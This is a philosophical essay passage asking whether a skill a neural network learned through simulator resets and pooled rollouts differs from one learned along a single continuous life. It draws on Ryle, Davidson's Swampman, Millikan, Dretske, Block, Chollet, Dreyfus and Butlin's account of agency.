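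A policy that runs without the simulator turns observations and memory into actions, just as one learned along a single life does. If both learners use the same network, the learner with one life could hold any parameters that the other can reach through resets. The proofs concern how likely a learner is to find a good policy and how much experience that takes. In the lever example, a learner with resets is certain to find the better policy, say "pull left", while a learner with one life has an even chance of choosing it and earns the same reward when it does.

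## Whether a competence depends on how it was acquired

A learner with one life could, by a very unlikely coincidence, end up with exactly the parameters that another learner found through resets. Suppose two walking robots run networks of the same design with identical parameters, one learned from millions of branches and the other along a single life. If both start with empty working memories, they will choose every action with the same probability in every situation, including situations that neither has met. If both keep learning by the same rule, the same experience will also change their networks in the same way.

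In practice, the two kinds of training produce different parameters, so it's hard to say whether a difference in competence comes from the history itself or only from the parameters it produced. In the imaginary case, the two robots have identical parameters, so if one has a competence that the other lacks, the difference must lie entirely in their histories.

### Competence as a disposition

Many philosophers would say that the two robots are equally competent. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to be intelligent is to have a rich set of dispositions, which are facts about what someone would do under various conditions. A vase is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish a disposition's strength, which is how reliably it shows itself under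 the right conditions, from its robustness, which is how wide a range of conditions it shows itself under. A dog that always sits for its master but ignores everyone else has a strong but not robust disposition to sit.

Both measures matter for a competence such as walking. Suppose one robot crosses dry floors 99% of the time and oily floors 30% of the time, while another manages 90% on both. The first is the better walker only where fewer than about 13% of floors are oily. Two robots with identical networks can't differ in either measure, so if competence is a disposition to succeed, they have the same competence. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that this holds for living things too, so that an exact physical replica of a trained animal would have the animal's abilities without ever having practised.

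Kasirzadeh and McGeer add a qualification from Ryle's distinction between habits and skills. Someone who ties a shoelace out of habit repeats what worked before. A skilled mountaineer adjusts to each new rock face and learns from it, and Ryle wrote of such a person that "the agent is still learning". Kasirzadeh and McGeer use this distinction to explain how a skill can cover an unlimited variety of situations, when it's hard to believe that a brain is prepared for all of them at any one moment. They suggest that it doesn't have to be, because a skilled person's brain keeps changing as new situations arise.

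By this standard, a robot whose parameters stay fixed after training has something between a habit and a skill. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, got faster over its first few turns of the cube but lost that adjustment when the researchers wiped its working memory. However, the standard depends on whether the learner is still adjusting, not on how it learned. Either of the two identical networks could go on learning or stop.

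Kasirzadeh and McGeer also point out that human abilities fade without practice, whereas a trained network keeps its abilities and a trainer can copy them whole into another machine. They suggest the constant upkeep may be why human abilities remain reliable in a wider range of conditions. If so, the advantage comes from how brains store skills, and even a brain that learned through resets would have it.

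The dispositional view is incomplete, though, because a disposition alone does not determine what counts as success. A robot that reliably topples over on ice has a disposition to topple, but we need a separate standard to classify this as a failure to walk rather than a skill at falling. Trainers can set that standard for a robot, while some philosophers look for an animal's standard in its past.

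### Swampman and the purpose of a heart

The most famous argument that the past matters comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to go on writing philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because it never learned the word. He didn't think an artificial or accidental origin rules out thought for ever, because Swampman only needs time to interact with the world.

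Unlike Swampman, both robots have a past. Each network has its present parameters because of earlier encounters with slopes, floors and falls, so Davidson's argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It might distinguish a network that has encountered only simulated stairs from one that has encountered real ones. But a single life can also take place in a simulator, as it did for most of the machines that researchers trained without resets.

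The philosopher Ruth Millikan gives the past a more specific role, which is to determine what things are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of such theories usually say that a thing's function is what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. *Learning and Selection* (2008) uses the heart as an example. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump because that is what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A heart too deformed to pump still has that function, so we can say that something is wrong with it. On this view, the past provides a standard of success that the disposition alone does not.

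On this account, two identical networks can have different functions. Suppose two maze-running programs always turn left, one because it learned there was cheese on the left and the other because it got a shock on the right. If someone removes the cheese, the first program's left turn no longer serves its function of getting cheese, but the second's still serves its function of avoiding the shock. The functions differ because the rewards differed. If both programs had learned to turn left for the cheese, one from many rollouts of the same states and the other along a single life, the function would be the same.

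Some philosophers have rejected these theories because they find it obvious that Swampman can think. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes a reply by Millikan and David Papineau, who say that their theories are empirical and don't analyse our everyday concepts, so intuitions about bizarre cases are weak evidence against them. If Millikan and Papineau are right, the intuition that two identical robots must be equally competent is weak evidence too.

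### Does selection favour a single life?

A theory based on natural selection can hardly require a competence to be acquired within one life, because natural selection works over many. A newborn foal's ability to stand has a function, although the foal has learned nothing yet. But most of what people know was not selected for in this way. The ability to recognise a proton, for example, did not help anyone's ancestors survive. Papineau therefore proposed that learning is also a kind of selection and can create functions directly.

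*Learning and Selection* tests this proposal using a definition from the philosopher of biology David Hull and two colleagues. They define selection as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, such that some variants are copied more than others. The copying is essential. Waves wear away soft rocks and leave the hard ones on the beach, but a rock's hardness is not *for* surviving the waves, because rocks don't produce more rocks like themselves.

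A pigeon that learns to peck a button for food seems to meet the definition of selection. It tries many behaviours, food follows only the pecks, and pecks become more common. Training a language model on groups of answers seems to meet it too. The answers vary, a program rewards some of them, and the next group contains more answers like those. Either both processes are selection or neither is, even though the pigeon learns over one life and the model learns from many rollouts of the same state.

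The paper concludes that much human learning is not selection. Children, for example, learn words without anyone systematically rewarding the right ones. Millikan explains the functions of learned things differently. In her account, evolution gave us mechanisms for forming beliefs, and the beliefs derive their functions from those mechanisms. Her account doesn't favour learning along a single life either, because a belief's function depends on the mechanism having been selected, not on how many times it has operated in the same situation.

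### Which individual learned?

The American philosopher Fred Dretske seems to offer more support for the importance of one life, since he held that an individual's behaviour counts as action only if that individual has learned. His theory, set out in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), has three conditions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

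1. Some state inside the bird occurs when there are red pellets in front of it.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, fails the second condition because no individual plant has learned this response.

When trainers pool experience from many branches, it is less obvious which individual has learned. For the walking robot ANYmal, the best candidate is the network, which controlled all the simulated copies and changed in response to what happened to them. A single copy is a weaker candidate because it supplied less than a four-thousandth of the experience behind each update. So is the real robot, which did no learning and received the finished network.

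The network appears to meet all three of Dretske's conditions. It has internal states that correlate with particular kinds of ground, it learned to move differently in those states, and it learned this because of that correlation. The conditions don't require the experiences to happen in sequence or to have different starting states. A bird that could learn from a thousand simultaneous meals would meet them as well as one that ate the meals one after another.

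The real robot is harder to classify. If the learner has to be the particular machine, a robot that receives a finished network is like a thermostat, which owes its abilities to its makers. But the same would be true of a second robot that received a copy of a network that had learned along one life. So the copying, rather than the pooling of branches, breaks the link between the individual and its learning. A supporter of Dretske might reply that the link isn't broken, because the copy's parameters result from what the original learned, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson only by chance.

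Dretske would probably have rejected both robots. Butlin notes that Dretske thought genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because he believed nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's book mentions artificial networks that learn.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Two systems that behave alike may differ in how they produce their behaviour, apart from any difference in how they acquired it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine that can hold any conversation of up to an hour. A large team first writes down every possible conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it searches again for conversations that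 match all the lines so far. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always gives a sensible answer.

Nobody could build Block's machine with ordinary matter. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that a conversation contains 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be possible to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly.

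Block's machine is unintelligent because it only searches a list, not because of its history. Its programmers did all the thinking, as the grandmasters do in his example of a man who plays two of them at chess by passing each one's moves on to the other. But Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He also allows that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, whoever built it, and that Martians might be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

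Block's argument therefore can't distinguish the two identical networks, since they process information identically, and it doesn't count against learning from branches in general. Go-Explore's recorded action sequences are rather like Block's list, but networks trained on branches usually can't work from such a list. A language model with eight billion 16-bit parameters stores about 130 billion bits, less than one bit for each of Block's possible opening sentences. But a learner with one life could in principle record whatever worked in each situation in a table and consult it from then on.

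Some philosophers don't accept that the inner process matters even here. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what reveals its lack of intelligence. Even on this view, identical networks would count as equally competent, because they behave identically.

### Skill that experience can buy

The French AI researcher François Chollet makes a different distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence if the learner had unlimited experience of that task, because enough experience can buy almost any level of skill. Intelligence, in his sense, is how efficiently a learner acquires new skills. Leaving out the details, his measure is

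efficiency = skill at tasks that require generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

By this measure, a robot hand that needed 13,000 years of simulated experience to learn to turn a Rubik's cube is a very poor learner, no matter how well it turns the cube.

Chollet's criticism is a serious one for many systems that learn from branches, but it is about the amount of experience and doesn't depend on resets. ANYmal's 34 days of experience would count the same if one robot had walked for 34 days without a restart. The criticism also applies to Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers, which learns from millions of requests without returning to an earlier state.

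Resets can even improve the score. In the button-pressing problem, a learner that can return to visited states reaches the same skill with far less experience than one that always restarts at the beginning, although some of that efficiency comes from the simulator.

A large amount of experience can also produce some ability to learn. After its long training, Jensen and colleagues' network could navigate a new maze without any change to its parameters. Chollet would want to test it on tasks that its developers hadn't anticipated, since all its mazes were of the same type. That is fair, and a learner with one life should face the same kind of test. Infants who have mastered slopes as crawlers fail such a test when they start to walk.

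Chollet's argument explains why people care how someone acquired a skill. If one student masters a chapter in ten hours and another needs a thousand, a teacher will expect the first to learn the next chapter faster. The time each student took is evidence of an ability that an exam on the chapter doesn't test. But if the two students' brains had become identical by the end of the chapter, the students would learn the next one at the same speed. Likewise, the two identical networks may have needed very different amounts of experience to reach their current state, but they are now equally good learners.

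### Having something at stake

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that people can't become experts without taking risks. He drew on phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Beginners, he argued, follow rules and don't feel responsible when the rules give a bad result. As situations become more complicated, learners have to choose a plan without knowing whether it will work, so they feel elated when it succeeds and regret it when it fails. Dreyfus held that learners who avoid these feelings by staying detached stop improving. He cited Patricia Benner's research on nurses, in which trainees who didn't become emotionally involved in their work failed to develop further.

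People, like neural networks, sometimes practise with resets, where every mistake can be undone and nothing seems to be at stake. A flight instructor can return a simulator to the same point in a landing ten times, and the pilot remembers each attempt, just as a network keeps what it has learned when its trainers restore its environment to an earlier state. Hardly anyone would say the pilot's ability to land differs in kind from that of someone who had practised only in real aircraft.

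Infants fall often and are rarely upset for long, which also makes it doubtful that learning requires serious risk. Dreyfus could reply that involvement doesn't require danger, since an infant still cares about reaching a toy or a parent. That seems right, but an infant could care just as much about a toy if someone could return the playroom to an earlier state.

Dreyfus's claim is also about how people become experts. Even if regret makes nurses pay attention to their mistakes, something else might have the same effect on a different learner. A falling reward changes a network's parameters whether or not the network feels regret. And if skill partly consists in caring about the outcome, neither of the identical networks has an advantage, because whatever one cares about now, the other does too.

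Enactivists, who see thinking as something a living creature does in dealing with its surroundings, have a broader objection. They hold that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive, and that its past dealings with the world have made it what it is. *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2018) proposes using these ideas to diagnose the limits of artificial agents at a time when reinforcement learning dominates. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) say that sensitivity to what is relevant in a context has been hard to engineer. A chess player shows this sensitivity when she smells smoke and stops thinking about the game, even though smoke is not part of its rules.

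If animals are better at this, a single continuous life might be part of the reason, but it can't be enough, because infants who have just started walking have spent months at the edges of slopes and still fail to see that this experience is relevant. The enactivist argument also combines having a body, living a single life and having to keep oneself alive, which don't have to occur together. The robot ANYmal has a body but not a single life, and a network could have a single life without having to keep itself alive. If an agent's past matters because of what it has left in the agent, two identical networks have gained the same thing from different histories. If what matters is being a living thing, neither network qualifies.

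### Learning from the results of one's own actions

Butlin defends a history-based view of agency whose conditions reinforcement learners can meet. He thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet because AlexNet, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, would count as an agent. AlexNet learned to give the right label when its internal state indicated a panda, but its labels had no effect on which photograph came next. Butlin thinks agents must have learned to act in certain ways because of what those actions made possible later. Their learning has to use information about how their outputs change the inputs they receive next, and it has to promote some kind of reward over a whole series of steps.

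He applies this test to several kinds of system:

| System | How it came to act as it does | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-playing network (DQN) | Learned from the scores that followed its actions | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | Repeated a task many times and averaged the rewards after each action | Yes |
| Either of these after training stops | The same | Yes |
| Imitator of a reinforcement learner | Learned from examples of the right action in each state | No |
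| Bandit learner | Learned which of several options pays best, when choosing one changes nothing else | Generally not |
| Planner | Calculated its actions from a model that programmers supplied | No |
| Language model trained only to predict text | Learned the next word in existing texts | No |

Monte Carlo control depends on repeated attempts, sometimes from a range of starting states, so a system can be restarted and still be an agent in Butlin's sense. He also argues that a system remains an agent after its parameters are fixed, because its behavior still results from what it learned.

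The imitator shows that Butlin does think history matters. It might behave exactly like the system it copied, but it never learned that one action leads to a better position for the next. Butlin would count both of the identical walking robots as agents, because each learned from the rewards that followed its own actions. If trainers had produced one of them by imitation, he would deny that it was an agent. Some methods train a second policy to imitate a first one so that it can run without the simulator. Oddly, the first policy would then be an agent and the second might not be, however well it did the job.

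Other philosophers define agency without reference to the past. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies it with the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems with a related ability, using a model to search ahead, may even act for reasons. MuZero, which searches in a model it has learned, seems to fit this description. A network that reacts to each situation without searching ahead would be a simpler kind of agent, whether it learned from many rollouts of the same state or along one life.

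Butlin's test also applies to language models that learn from rewards. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it responds to next, and the reward depends on the whole answer, so this training seems to provide what the test requires, while predicting existing text does not. But if we treat the whole answer as a single action, the model is closer to a bandit learner. The case for agency is clearer when the trainer restarts answers from the middle, as VinePPO does, because the model then learns from how each step changed its chances of success. Butlin thinks agents have to learn from this kind of information, and here the model gets it from resets.
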